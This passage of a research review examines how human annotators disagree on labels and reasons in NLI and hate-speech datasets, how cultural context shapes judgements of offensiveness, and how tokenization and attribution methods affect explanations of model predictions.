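Bogaert and colleagues also warn that tied scores can inflate correlations, so they interpret the improvement with caution. Another reason for caution is that the measure compares models only with other models, and two groups can be equally consistent while highlighting different words. On one news text, readers mostly marked the sources, dates and figures, while the models put more weight on quotation marks and the verb "commente" (comments). On one opinion piece, readers chose judgemental verbs such as "gausser" (mock), while the models favoured connectives such as "toutefois" (however).

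All 42 readers classified one opinion piece as opinion, but only 43 of the 100 models did, and the rest classified it as news. The most important words for the two sets of models hardly overlapped. The models that chose opinion usually gave the most weight to "raison", from an idiom meaning "to be right to", which the readers also considered the most important word. The models that chose news focused on the text's only quoted sentence and the verb that introduced it. Both sets gave weight to the opening quotation mark and the first word, "Aujourd'hui" (today), probably because of their position.

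In this case the explanations varied with the predictions, as they should. The text contained cues for both labels, and models of equal overall accuracy weighted them differently. The readers didn't find it ambiguous, though, so disagreement among models is not a reliable sign that a text is ambiguous to people. Agreement among models is not a reliable sign that a text is clear to people either, since all 100 models gave the same label to the news text that six readers called opinion.

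The study covers only ten texts, one model and one attribution method, but it shows that perfect stability is too high a standard, because people who agree on a label don't highlight the same words either.

### Different labels and different reasons

Highlights show where people found their evidence but not how they reasoned from it. Researchers have studied the reasoning mostly through natural language inference, a task in which an annotator reads a premise and a hypothesis and chooses one of three labels. The label is entailment if the hypothesis is true given the premise, contradiction if it is false given the premise, and neutral if the premise doesn't determine whether it is true or false.

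People often choose different labels for the same pair of sentences. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) uses Barbara Plank's term human label variation for cases in which annotators have valid reasons for their different labels. It calls a label an annotation error if the reason behind it is invalid.

Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023), in *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI*, built the LiveNLI dataset to find out why people label the same pair differently. They asked 48 native English speakers to label 122 pairs and explain each choice as they made it, and collected at least ten explanations per pair. In many earlier datasets, people explained labels that someone else had chosen.

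Jiang and colleagues found that annotators were answering different questions in 28 of the 122 pairs. In one pair, the premise was that most pundits sided with George Stephanopoulos, who argued that only air strikes would be politically acceptable, and the hypothesis was that he had a very large following among pundits because of this view. On average, annotators put 40% of their weight on entailment and 30% on each of the other two labels. Some were deciding whether "most pundits" amounts to a very large following. Others accepted that it does and were deciding whether his view on air strikes was the reason for it.

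Annotators can also give the same label for different reasons, which Jiang and colleagues call within-label variation. In one pair, a speaker complained of being sick of winter, and the hypothesis was "I'm so sick of summer". One annotator chose contradiction because the speaker was talking about winter, not summer. Another chose it because someone who hates the dead look of winter probably loves summer. Jiang and colleagues found 16 such cases, in about 13% of the pairs.

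Twelve of the pairs came from items on which all five original annotators had agreed. New annotators disagreed about these too, and gave legitimate reasons. So agreement among five people doesn't guarantee that a text has only one reasonable reading.

### The same highlights with different reasons

*LITEX* (2025) sorts written reasons into eight types. Six depend on the text: what a word refers to, sentence structure, word meaning, implied meaning, logical conflict, and missing information. The other two depend on knowledge of the world, either facts or expectations about how people and things normally behave.

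A trained annotator applied these types to the explanations of 1,002 sentence pairs, each with one label and three explanations by different people. For 613 of the pairs, or 61%, the explanations included more than one type. This figure is not directly comparable to the 13% in LiveNLI, because Jiang and colleagues counted only explanations that focused on different parts of the sentences or made different assumptions, while *LITEX* counts any difference of type. The explanations in *LITEX* also came from people justifying a label they had been given. Still, the types seem reasonably clear, because a second annotator agreed closely with the first on a separate sample of 201 explanations.

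People can highlight the same words for different reasons, which the highlights alone don't show. *On Human Label Variation and Explanations in Natural Language Inference* (Peng, 2025) gives an example with the premise "A man in an Alaska sweatshirt stands behind a counter" and the hypothesis "The man is wearing a tank top". Two people chose contradiction and highlighted "sweatshirt" and "tank top". One explained that the man could not be wearing both. The other explained that people in Alaska don't usually wear tank tops because it is cold. The second reason depends on the word "Alaska", which isn't among the shared highlights, and on the assumption that the man is in Alaska.

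A measure that compares highlights would treat these two explanations as identical. *LITEX* shows that people also sometimes highlight different words but give essentially the same reason, and such a measure can miss that agreement. For the sweatshirt pair, one person might mark only "sweatshirt" and another only "tank top", although both mean that nobody wears the two together. In the French study, the readers' agreement on the top word could therefore overstate or understate how far they agreed on their reasons.

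*LITEX* also tested whether highlights help language models write explanations like those people write. GPT-4o produced several explanations for each pair, and the researchers placed these and the human explanations on a map where similar meanings lie close together. They counted the pairs for which the area spanned by the model's explanations contained at least one human explanation. These made up 22% of pairs when the model had only the sentences and the label, 14% when it first had to choose words to highlight, and 56% when it had descriptions and examples of the eight types. DeepSeek-v3 and Llama 3.3 gave similar results.

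The measure favours variety, so a model that spreads its explanations over eight types has an advantage. Even so, the result is not evidence that choosing the right words brings a model closer to the reasons people have in mind.

### Annotators who agree on the label

People can share a reason and choose different labels, as well as choose the same label for different reasons (within-label variation). Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, studied both by applying the eight types to LiveNLI and to Weber-Genzel and colleagues' VariErr. In each dataset they followed four annotators who had labelled the same items.

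When all four annotators agreed on the label, any two of them gave the same type of reason 76% of the time in VariErr and 62% in LiveNLI. When the four were split as evenly as possible across the three labels, the figures were 50% and 54%. Agreement on the label is therefore a rather weak sign of agreement on the reason, especially in LiveNLI.

Hong and colleagues found that pairs of annotators agreed more on the label when their reason types matched than they did on the reason type when their labels matched. This held in both datasets after correction for chance. The difference comes partly from the types themselves. A logical conflict almost always leads to the label "contradiction", and pointing out that something isn't mentioned mostly leads to "neutral", so matching types often determine the label, while a label leaves the choice of type much more open.

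Individual annotators also favored different kinds of reasons. In LiveNLI, one annotator relied on expectations about the world in 54% of explanations, and another in 16%. In VariErr, one annotator justified 44% of labels by saying that the premise didn't mention something, compared with 28% for another. If a dataset keeps only one person's reason for each text, it will also record that person's habits.

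### Replacing a sentence with an image

People's reasons can also change when their labels don't. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 225 sentence pairs whose premises were originally photo captions. Five people judged each hypothesis against the caption, and later the same five judged it against the photograph. Each time they gave a label, a reason and a confidence rating.

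Showing annotators the photograph did not clearly change how much they disagreed overall, even though a photograph contains more information than its caption. Disagreement fell for 63 items and rose for 85. In one item where it rose, all five annotators chose neutral when judging whether "A man, a gun, and a dog" meant that a hunter was posing with his dog. When they saw the photograph, two stayed with neutral, two chose contradiction because the man was shooting and not posing, and one chose entailment because he was hunting.

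In 170 of the 225 items, the amount of disagreement or the mix of labels changed. For these items, Riedler and colleagues compared each annotator's two explanations, 850 pairs in all. They set aside 31 pairs and found four patterns in the rest.

| Label | Reason | Pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | 234 | Neither the caption nor the photograph shows a girl's age (neutral both times) |
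| Same | Different | 157 | The girl is playing, not learning a new program; then, her parents aren't in the photograph (contradiction both times) |
| Different | Different | 414 | A balloon ride might be a city tour (neutral); the photograph rules this out (contradiction) |
| Different | Same | 14 | The people could be in Colorado (neutral); there is no evidence that it is Colorado (contradiction) |

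The reason differed in 157 (40%) of the 391 pairs where the label stayed the same. These pairs come only from items whose pattern of labels had changed, so the figure probably overstates how often reasons change in general. One author sorted all the pairs, and a second checked 101 of them and agreed on 89%.

The evidence was different, and a reason should change when the evidence does, so most of these changes are not a sign of unreliable annotators. But people, like models, can keep the same label while changing their reasoning.

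On a scale from 1 to 6, annotators' average confidence was about 5.4 when all five agreed and about 4.7 when they split three to two, which suggests that many held competing interpretations with some confidence. Most annotators were fluent but non-native speakers of English. Three were authors of the paper, but the main findings held without their answers.

### Errors and different uses of the labels

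Some disagreement comes from misreading rather than ambiguity in the text. Jiang and colleagues found six responses, across three items, whose explanations showed that the annotator had misread the sentences. All six had labels that differed from everyone else's.

Weber-Genzel and colleagues looked for errors more systematically. Four annotators labelled 500 sentence pairs and wrote a one-sentence reason for every label. At least a month later, they reviewed everyone's reasons, including their own, without being told who had written them, and judged whether each reason supported its label. A label counted as an error if every annotator who had chosen it later rejected their own reason for it.

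By this rule, 129 of the 878 labels were errors. On a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, annotators' agreement on the original labels was 0.35. It rose to 0.50 when reasons rejected by the annotators who wrote them were excluded, and to 0.69 when only reasons accepted by at least two of the other three annotators were kept. Some increase is inevitable, because removing reasons that others reject tends to remove the unusual labels.

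The average pair had 1.76 labels at first, 1.50 after the annotators corrected their own work and 1.28 after their colleagues judged it, so some variation remained. These pairs came from items on which earlier annotators had disagreed, so ordinary text would probably show less variation.

Whether a label counts as an error or as variation depends on who judges it. In one example, the premise was that a newspaper preprint can cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and the hypothesis was that preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator chose entailment with the reason "5 dollars for a piece of newspaper", but all four annotators later rejected that reason, including the one who wrote it. Another chose contradiction because the text mentions cents, not dollars. This annotator also withdrew the reason, but two of the other three accepted it. Weber-Genzel and colleagues would count the contradiction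 label as an error because its own annotator withdrew the reason, but it would be valid if the other annotators decided.

Other disagreements concern the labels. In the table's Colorado example, the annotator gave the same reason both times, that nothing establishes where the people are, but first chose neutral and then contradiction. Hong and colleagues found the same kind of disagreement between two people judging whether an author's hunches about agency management were unrealistic. Both pointed out that this isn't stated in the premise, but one chose neutral and the other contradiction. They seem to have understood the text the same way and disagreed about what "contradiction" means. It would be a mistake to treat such a case as evidence that the text is ambiguous.

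Written reasons make these cases visible, but collecting and checking them takes a lot of time. In VariErr, each annotator spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second, for only 500 items. Weber-Genzel and colleagues found that GPT-4 could do part of the checking. Of the 100 labels it rated most suspect, 46 were errors, compared with 47 of the top 100 in a ranking based on the other annotators' approval. Across all the labels, GPT-4's ranking was much worse than the annotator-based one. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) analyzes the same data statistically to estimate how hard each item is separately from lasting differences between annotators.

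### One person's reason as a standard

Researchers often judge a model's explanation by comparing it with a human one. For example, *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (Brandl and Eberle, 2024) assesses how plausible people would find the words that models cite for their own answers. If each text has only one human rationale, this comparison can penalise a model for agreeing with a different, equally reasonable person. In LiveNLI, even when all four annotators chose the same label, an explanation that copied one annotator's type of reason would differ from another's 38% of the time.

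Relying on a single rationale is hardest to justify when the text is ambiguous, because a second annotator may read it differently. But human reasons are not all equally good. Accepting all of them would let a model pass by matching someone who had misread "cents" as "dollars". A sounder standard would collect reasons from several people, remove those that fail a later check, and compare the model with the rest. Where annotators give the same reason but different labels, their instructions need revising before anyone compares a model with the answers.

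Language models are a poor substitute for the missing annotators. Kulmizev, Lombart and colleagues (2026), in *Label and Explanation Variation in LLM-Based Annotation*, gave models the same instructions as human annotators. Groups of models could produce a mix of labels similar to people's, but their explanations were longer and much less varied in style.

Checking by colleagues can also miss errors that come from assumptions they share. The annotators of VariErr were master's students in computational linguistics and the paper's first author. If they had all grown up with the norm against wearing white to a funeral, which *LITEX* also uses as an example, they would approve a reason based on it, and a second round among them would not reveal that the reason is wrong where the norm doesn't hold.

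## When meaning depends on culture

People who share a culture can approve a reason that readers elsewhere would reject, as the funeral example showed. Offensive language is a good case for studying this problem because researchers have collected many judgements of it from different countries, and because whether a word offends often depends on who is speaking and who is listening.

"Queer" is an insult in "Get out of here, you queer". In "He called me a queer on the bus", the writer quotes the insult to complain about it. In "Proud to be queer", it is a reclaimed term, one that the people it once insulted now use for themselves. In some British dialects and older speech, "I came over all queer" means "I suddenly felt ill".

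### A heat map over a disputed word

Suppose a detector labels all four sentences offensive, and a heat map puts nearly all the weight on "queer" each time. The maps may be faithful, and they help a moderator who knows the four uses, because they suggest that the detector reacts to the word regardless of context. But a moderator who knows the word only as an insult would find all four maps convincing.

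The map is harder to interpret when the detector is right. Suppose it labels "Proud to be queer" harmless, and the map shows "queer" raising the score for offensiveness and "proud" lowering it. This would fit a model that recognises when people are describing themselves, but also one that adds 0.6 for "queer", subtracts 0.5 for "proud" and flags any text that scores above 0.5. The second model would also label "Proud I got that queer sacked" harmless, with the same score of 0.1. Testing the detector on a changed sentence like this can distinguish the two models, but the original heat map can't.

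Lamsiyah and Mitkov (2026) make a similar point about moderation in *Why Current XAI Is Not Enough for Arabic NLP*, a survey of explanation methods for Arabic. A word can be harmful, quoted, reclaimed or specific to a dialect, and its effect can also depend on its target or the meme it appears in.

### Offensiveness in eight regions

In *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2023) measured how judgements of offensive language vary around the world. They recruited 4,309 people from 21 countries, grouped into eight regions, and asked each person to rate 40 English comments on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". Five of the comments were harmless and included to check that people were paying attention. Half the participants received a definition of extremely offensive language, and the other half used their own idea of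 it. Everyone also answered 36 questions about their moral values.

*D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) presents a dataset with the same 4,309 participants and the same 4,554 comments. The two papers therefore count as one body of evidence, although *D3CODE* gives more detail about how the team chose the comments. All came from two public collections that already had toxicity ratings. Half had ratings near the middle of the scale, where earlier annotators had disagreed most. Another 40% mentioned a group defined by gender, sexual orientation or religion, and the remaining 10% expressed a moral sentiment, according to an automatic tagger.

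This selection favours hard cases, so the results don't show how often people disagree about ordinary text. The participants all reported reading English well, and the comments were all in English, so an insult that exists only in Hindi or Arabic could not appear.

Average ratings were highest in the Arab region (1.19) and Latin America (1.13), and lowest in Oceania (0.80) and the Sinosphere (0.80), which here covers China and several other East and Southeast Asian countries. Of the 28 pairs of regions, 25 differed significantly. The differences remained after adjusting for age, gender and socio-economic status. They were smaller but still significant among people who had received the definition.

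Yet region is a weak predictor of how a person will rate a comment. Differences between individuals accounted for 39.5% of the variation in ratings, compared with 2.9% for countries and 0.7% for regions. The regional differences are statistically significant mainly because the study was large enough to detect small gaps. The largest gap between two regions was 0.39 points, while the standard deviation within those regions was 1.2 to 1.5 points.

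Two of the six moral values on the questionnaire, Care (avoiding harm to others) and Purity (avoiding bodily or spiritual contamination), partly accounted for the link between region and ratings, but their effect was also small. People whose Care score was one point above their country's average rated comments 0.14 points more offensive, and for Purity the difference was 0.05 points. In the Sinosphere, higher scores went with slightly lower ratings, and Davani and colleagues suspect that the Chinese sample, which had an unusual age profile, caused this.

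Grouping people more finely didn't produce much agreement either. In *D3CODE*, Davani and colleagues measured how much people in each region agreed with each other and with people from elsewhere. On a scale where 1 is complete agreement, scores ranged from 0.09 to 0.14 within regions and from 0.09 to 0.11 with outsiders. They also sorted participants into six groups by moral profile. Agreement was 0.18 in one of these groups but 0.07 in another, lower than in any region.

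### What this does to a single gold label

Most datasets combine several people's ratings into one "gold" label by majority vote, and researchers train and test models against that label. *D3CODE* shows that the majority label can depend on where the raters live. One comment complained about transgender athletes and blamed feminism. Majorities in the Arab region, Latin America, North America and Oceania found it offensive, but majorities in the other four regions did not.

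Such examples are weaker evidence than they look, because a region might supply only three ratings for a comment. Suppose everyone had a 50% chance of finding a comment offensive. With three raters in each of eight regions, the regional majorities would still split four against four 27% of the time. The regional averages are better evidence of cultural differences than any single comment. Replacing one gold label with eight regional labels would still hide most of the disagreement, which is within regions.

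The regions disagreed more about comments that mentioned social groups than about other comments. A detector is also likely to weigh words such as "Muslim" and "transgender" heavily. A heat map can correctly show that "transgender" raised the score, but it doesn't show whose judgements the detector learned this from.

Davani and colleagues compared those judgements with scores from Perspective API, a widely used commercial tool that rates text for toxicity. The scores correlated most with majority ratings in Latin America and the Arab region, and least with those in Oceania and the Sinosphere. They also matched the ratings of people who scored high on Care slightly better. Some mismatch is unsurprising because toxicity and offensiveness are different, but that alone doesn't explain why it varied by region.

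### The highlights in HateXplain

The cross-cultural study collected ratings but didn't ask people which words had offended them. The best-known source of that information is *HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020), a dataset of 20,148 Twitter and Gab posts found by searching for words on a list. Three paid online workers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and named any community it targeted. The majority label became the gold label. Mathew and colleagues set aside the 919 posts on which all three workers chose different labels.

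If the majority label was hate speech or offensive, two or three workers then highlighted the words that justified it. The team tried to send each post back to the workers who had labelled it, but this wasn't always possible, so some workers had to justify another person's label. On average, workers marked between five and six of the roughly 23 tokens in a post.

Three words, two slurs and a name for Muslims, appear in the human highlights of 30% of the hateful posts. For offensive posts, the top three words appear in 47%. This concentration probably comes partly from the word list used to find the posts. A model could therefore match many of the human highlights by learning a short vocabulary, without recognising how people are using the words.

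The dataset has no highlights for normal posts, even though these could teach a model about harmless uses of slurs. Mathew and colleagues point out that Black Americans often use a form of one slur among themselves, and that a detector may flag an affectionate remark containing it. If workers recognised such a remark as friendly and labelled it normal, the dataset doesn't record what persuaded them. The team also replaced usernames with a placeholder, which protects the writers but removes a clue to who is speaking.

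To train models on the highlights, Mathew and colleagues averaged them across workers and converted the averages into weights that sum to 1:

weightᵢ = exp(hᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(hⱼ / τ)

Here hᵢ is the share of workers who marked word i, and τ, the temperature, controls how strongly the weights concentrate on the most-marked words. For example, if all three workers marked the first word of a four-word post, one marked the second and nobody marked the others, the weights with τ = 1 are 0.44, 0.23, 0.16 and 0.16. With τ = 0.2 they are 0.95, 0.03, 0.01 and 0.01, so the second word gets almost no weight. If that word is a coded insult that only one worker recognised, the model barely learns about it.

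*Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports annotator agreement in HateXplain of 0.42 for labels and 0.49 for highlights, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is chance. (Mathew and colleagues reported 0.46.) Taking a majority vote on each word discards the minority's choices. Muscato and colleagues instead trained models on soft rationales, which keep the share of annotators who highlighted each word.

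They conclude that softer versions generally give better results, but their figures are mixed. For one training method on HateXplain, soft labels and rationales raised the overlap between the model's highlights and people's from 0.65 to 0.68. On a Portuguese dataset, they lowered it from 0.75 to 0.66. Both comparisons use the majority's highlights, which favours a model trained on them.

Some of HateXplain's labels are also questionable. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) tested a model on 1,922 of the posts, and 597 of its labels disagreed with the gold label. Two researchers reviewed those 597 posts and judged 335 of the gold labels to be problematic. For example, some posts labelled normal contained derogatory remarks about a group. The researchers did not review the other posts, so the number of problematic labels among them is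 unknown. Their judgement is also only one view of what is offensive, and readers elsewhere might agree with the original workers.

### Barking dogs in Hindi

Many insults contain no slur, though a few slurs may dominate an English dataset. *X-MuTeST* (Rehman, Kasu and colleagues, 2026) includes a Hindi post that it translates as "Whoever feels offended, let them comment, dogs are allowed to bark". The human annotators highlighted "dogs", the verb "bark" and an idiom for taking offence that literally refers to the sting of chilli. GPT-3.5, Llama 3.1 and a Mistral model listed "dogs" but missed the other two. Rehman and colleagues describe the missed parts as very offensive in Hindi and say the models missed them because they do not account for the social and cultural side of the language.

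In this example, the models' lists differ from a Hindi speaker's judgement, but that doesn't show what the models relied on. The researchers prompted the models to name the hateful words, so the lists are the models' own accounts, not measurements of what influenced them. A model might be influenced by "bark" without listing it. Also, "bark" is insulting only when the sentence has cast the critics as dogs, and highlighting words separately doesn't show that connection.

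For the benchmark, three annotators per language marked the hateful words in 6,004 Hindi, 4,492 Telugu and 6,334 English posts. Rehman and colleagues tested both prompted models and smaller classifiers trained on the posts. Overlap in the table is the token F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1. It combines the share of the words the system chose that annotators had also marked with the share of the words annotators marked that the system also chose.

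| Language | Accuracy: GPT-4o | Accuracy: Llama 3.1 | Accuracy: X-MuTeST | Overlap: GPT-4o | Overlap: Llama 3.1 | Overlap: X-MuTeST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telugu | 64.8% | 63.6% | 88.8% | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Hindi | 54.6% | 51.7% | 87.5% | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| English | 78.0% | 75.6% | 86.0% | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.51 |

The prompted models did worst in Hindi, where about two thirds of the posts are harmless. A system that called every post harmless would have been right more often than either model. These models date from 2024, so newer ones may do better. The team converted the Telugu posts automatically from Latin into Telugu script, and Rehman and colleagues suspect that conversion errors hurt the prompted models.

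X-MuTeST's own explanations combine two lists of words, one of which comes from a method that scores each word using the single words, pairs and triples that contain it. The formula compares the model's output for the whole text with its output for each phrase alone. Taken literally, this would give high scores to phrases that have little effect, because their outputs differ most from the original. The intended comparison is presumably between the outputs for the whole text and for the text without the phrase.

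The other list contains the words that Llama 3.1 picked. The final explanation is every word on either list. This can make the explanation more plausible, but Llama's words aren't evidence of what the separate classifier used. In Hindi, Llama's list alone had an overlap of 0.426 with people's highlights, and the combined list had 0.434. The benchmark's averages don't show whether the trained system catches idiomatic insults like the one about barking.

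### Four levels of explanation

Lamsiyah and Mitkov offer a way to describe what is missing from such explanations. They distinguish four levels:

| Level | What it should explain | Example for a flagged comment |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Why the model gave this output | Which words raised the score |
| Model | Which internal activity produced the output | A layer that distinguishes dialects |
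| Linguistic | Which features of the language mattered | A word ending, a vowel mark or a dialect phrase |
| Socio-cultural | How context and social norms shaped the reading | Whether a term is reclaimed, or which moderation norm applies |

A single written word in Arabic can contain "and", "with", "book" and "their", so a score for that word covers what English would write as several words. Writers usually omit short vowels, and the same three letters can spell "knowledge", "flag" or "he taught". A high score on such a word doesn't show which part or which meaning the model used. If software removes vowel marks or splits words before the model runs, the map of scores may not even show the units the model received.

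According to Lamsiyah and Mitkov, most work on explaining Arabic classifiers covers only individual predictions. It applies LIME, SHAP, attention weights or similar scores to classifiers for sentiment, hate speech, fake news and spam, then shows a few highlighted examples. Studies often report accuracy without testing whether the explanations are faithful or stable. Much less work covers translation, summarising and dialogue.

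The exceptions are scattered. At the model and linguistic levels, Abdelali and colleagues looked for information about word structure, grammar and dialect in the internal activity of Arabic models. At the socio-cultural level, Al-Ansari and colleagues asked Arabic speakers how informative they found different explanations of hate speech detection. Other researchers have begun to look for neurons linked to particular cultures.

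The survey is not systematic and doesn't count how many papers reach each level, so "most" is the judgement of two specialists. It also covers only work described as explanation or diagnosis. Still, the pattern is consistent with the tools, since methods that score words can only be used to answer questions about words.

The fourth level is the hardest to test because a socio-cultural explanation can easily become a plausible story about the comment that explains little about the model. To check whether a detector recognises reclaimed use, a researcher could keep the comment the same and change a statement about who wrote it. If the output never changes, the detector isn't using that information, even if a written explanation cites it.

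### Training models on human reasons

Another response is to teach models which words people consider important. Most versions add a penalty to the usual training objective:

total loss = classification loss + λ × mismatch with human highlights

λ sets how much the mismatch matters. Rehman and colleagues calculate the mismatch by adding up −log(attention) over the words that people marked. If the model gives "bark" 5% of its attention, that word adds 3.0 to the mismatch. At 40%, it adds only 0.9, so training pushes the model to attend to the marked words.

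In *Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection with Moral Rationales*, Vargas, Trager and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to moral reasons. They used 7,000 Brazilian Portuguese Instagram comments in which experts had labelled moral themes such as harm, cheating or betrayal and marked the words that expressed them. They hope that moral themes carry over between cultures better than lists of insults do.

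The table compares classifiers trained without and with human highlights. The figures for the first three languages come from Rehman and colleagues, who use the same phrase-based explanation method in both cases. The Portuguese figures come from Vargas and colleagues, who use attention weights. Sufficiency is the drop in probability, so lower is better.

| Language | Accuracy | Overlap with people | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
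|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telugu | 86.0% → 87.4% | 0.56 → 0.58 | 0.69 → 0.72 | 0.09 → 0.07 |
| Hindi | 85.4% → 85.9% | 0.39 → 0.40 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.65 → 0.56 |
| English | 83.1% → 84.3% | 0.39 → 0.47 | 0.75 → 0.84 | 0.09 → 0.08 |
| Portuguese | 90.3% → 91.1% | 0.85 → 0.90 | 0.17 → 0.15 | 0.07 → 0.04 |

Almost every figure improves, but most improve only a little. The accuracy gain in Portuguese is six more correct labels on a test set of 700 comments. In Hindi, overlap with people's highlights barely changed, although missing cultural knowledge in Hindi was one of the reasons for building the benchmark. Hindi also has by far the worst sufficiency. Even after training, keeping only the top five tokens lowers the model's probability by 0.56 on average, so the cited words omit much of what the model uses. Telugu comments average only six or seven words, so five tokens can cover much of the text,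 and a good sufficiency score is easier to get.

These differences are small enough for the random seed to matter. Muscato and colleagues used one fixed seed in a related comparison. Equally accurate models can explain the same prediction very differently, so a difference of a few hundredths in a single run is weak evidence of improvement.

The measured benefit can also depend on the attribution method. In *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection*, Qureshi, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to match human highlights on English posts from HateXplain and on posts in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. They used four methods to compute the model's own highlights. On the English posts, attention weights overlapped most with people's highlights (about 0.6) and LIME least (about 0.2). On the Hinglish posts, LIME overlapped most, at up to 0.45, while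 attention reached only about 0.2. Integrated Gradients was usually the most faithful in tests that removed the words each method identified as important.

Training with highlights improved the F1 score for detection, which balances missed posts against false alarms, by at most 0.02 on either dataset. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that it also improved plausibility and faithfulness. But they report no explanation scores for the classifiers trained without highlights, so the size of any improvement is unknown.

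### Whose reasons the model learns

The main objection to this training is that the highlights reflect the culture of the people who made them. A model that matches the highlights better is more plausible to those annotators, but testing it against their highlights can't show whether other readers would agree. Vargas and colleagues used two expert annotators for the moral highlights and treated the first one's marks as correct.

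The X-MuTeST annotators initially agreed on 61% to 80% of their marks. Rehman and colleagues then gave them more guidance and had them annotate the data again, until agreement scores rose above 0.8. Repeating the annotation with more guidance removes careless errors, but it can also remove real differences between readers. Some of the early disagreements may have reflected the different regions of India the annotators came from.

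*MFTCXplain* (Trager, Vargas and colleagues, 2025) shows how thin the evidence for a claim about several cultures can be. The benchmark has 3,000 tweets in English, Italian, Persian and Portuguese, with labels for hate speech and moral themes and highlighted text for each theme. Two people annotated each Portuguese tweet, but the other languages had one annotator each. The researchers checked the annotations by discussing them with the annotators, and acknowledge that the annotators' education and politics may have influenced the results.

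A GPT-4o model and Llama 3.3 identified hate speech fairly well, with F1 scores from 0.61 to 0.84. On moral themes they scored between 0.18 and 0.44, even though a prediction counted as correct if it matched any of the one to three themes a person had chosen. In Portuguese, at most 34% of the words highlighted by either a model or a person were highlighted by both, on the benchmark's basic measure. The overlap between the two human annotators was about 63%, after a discussion that had raised their agreement. The other languages have no such human figure, so a mismatch there could reflect the model's error or one person's view.

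Trager and colleagues also found that hateful tweets in Portuguese and Persian more often focused on unfairness, while those in English and Italian emphasised degradation. This could be a cultural difference, but the tweets also had different subjects. The Portuguese tweets were from the days when Brazil's justice minister resigned, and many of the Italian ones were about immigration.

Highlights can also fail when the offence isn't in any particular word. One comment in Vargas and colleagues' data says that if someone threw a work booklet, the document that records a Brazilian's employment, there wouldn't be one person left. For a Brazilian reader, the joke is that these people would run from a job. Annotators labelled the comment hateful, though none of its words is an insult. Llama labelled a set of such comments correctly when the prompt explained the moral themes, and incorrectly when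 the prompt gave only a definition of hate speech. Vargas and colleagues found that translating the comments into English made detection worse, perhaps because this kind of meaning was lost.

In a stronger test, researchers would ask people from several communities to highlight the same texts, train a model on one community's highlights and check it against another's. None of these studies did this. The cross-cultural data on offensiveness suggest that researchers should also keep each annotator's highlights, because a single average for each country would hide most of the variation.

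### What readers want from an explanation

Readers may also differ in what they consider a good explanation. *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research* (Peters and Carman, 2024) reviews psychological studies of how people explain behaviour. Participants in the United States tended to point to a person's character, beliefs or wishes. Participants in countries such as India, South Korea, Saudi Arabia and China gave more weight to roles, norms and circumstances. For example, someone might say that a nurse helped a patient because she is kind, or because helping patients is her job. In other experiments, East Asian participants preferred more detailed explanations and more indirect communication than Western participants did.

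Peters and Carman argue that most explanations of AI follow the first pattern because they describe what happened inside the system. A heat map does this too. For a flagged comment, an explanation of the other kind might be that the forum bans a certain word, whoever uses it. This would come closer to Lamsiyah and Mitkov's socio-cultural level, and many moderators in any country would probably find it useful.

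However, people who explain a nurse's actions by her role may not want a classifier explained in the same way, and Peters and Carman say they know of no study that has tested this. They reviewed 206 studies, published between 2012 and mid-2022, in which people evaluated AI explanations. Only seven considered explanations based on things like social rules or context, and none compared how people from different cultures respond to the two kinds of explanation.

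Few of the studies would have revealed a cultural difference anyway. In 193 of the 206 (93.7%), the researchers showed no awareness that culture might affect their results. Almost half did not report where their participants came from. Of the 107 that did, 87 (81.3%) had participants only from Western, industrialised and wealthy democracies, and 63 of those 87 drew conclusions about users or people in general. Peters and Carman also examined 34 literature reviews of such studies, and 28 did not mention cultural differences.

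*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports that direct cross-cultural studies of people's preferences are still scarce, and that most of the available research concerns attitudes and trust. It cites one study in which gender, age and education were strongly linked to attitudes towards AI, while national culture mattered less. If preferences for explanations follow the same pattern, a system that chose its style of explanation by the user's country would often choose wrongly, and asking the user would work better.

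## Explanations across languages

An explanation in the user's preferred style is of little use if the user can't read its language, or if explanations are less accurate in the user's language. Language affects token scores because the tokenizer splits text in some languages into many more pieces than in others. It also affects written explanations, since a model can read a text in Hindi and explain its answer in English.

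### How splitting a word spreads its score

A multilingual tokenizer shares one vocabulary among many languages. Multilingual BERT has about 106,000 entries for 104 languages, while the separate BERT models for English, Chinese, Spanish, French and Hindi have about 167,000 between them. The multilingual tokenizer therefore splits words that a specialised one keeps whole. *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* (Zhao and Aletras, 2024) gives the example of "desagradable", Spanish for "unpleasant". A Spanish BERT keeps it as one token, while multilingual BERT splits it into "desa", "grada" and "ble", which hides the word's real parts, "des-" (un-) and "agradable" (pleasant).

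Suppose that "desagradable" (unpleasant) adds 0.6 to a model's score for a negative review, and "largo" (long) adds 0.3. If the tokenizer splits "desagradable" into three pieces and the model responds only when all three are present, Shapley averaging gives each piece 0.2. The heat map shows "largo" as the most important token, although the model relied twice as much on "desagradable".

If a word with a score of 0.6 is split into three pieces, adding the pieces' scores restores the 0.6. *DePass* (2025), which presents an attribution method whose scores add up to the output, recommends this kind of grouping to get scores per word. Adding is less safe with other methods. If removing any piece destroys the whole effect, deleting one piece at a time would give each piece 0.6 and the word 1.8. With attention weights, a word can get a higher total just by having more pieces.

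Splitting also makes scores harder to compute, because each extra token doubles the number of subsets to test. *The Query Channel* (2026) argues that with a fixed number of model runs, very fine splitting may limit how well deletion methods recover faithful scores.

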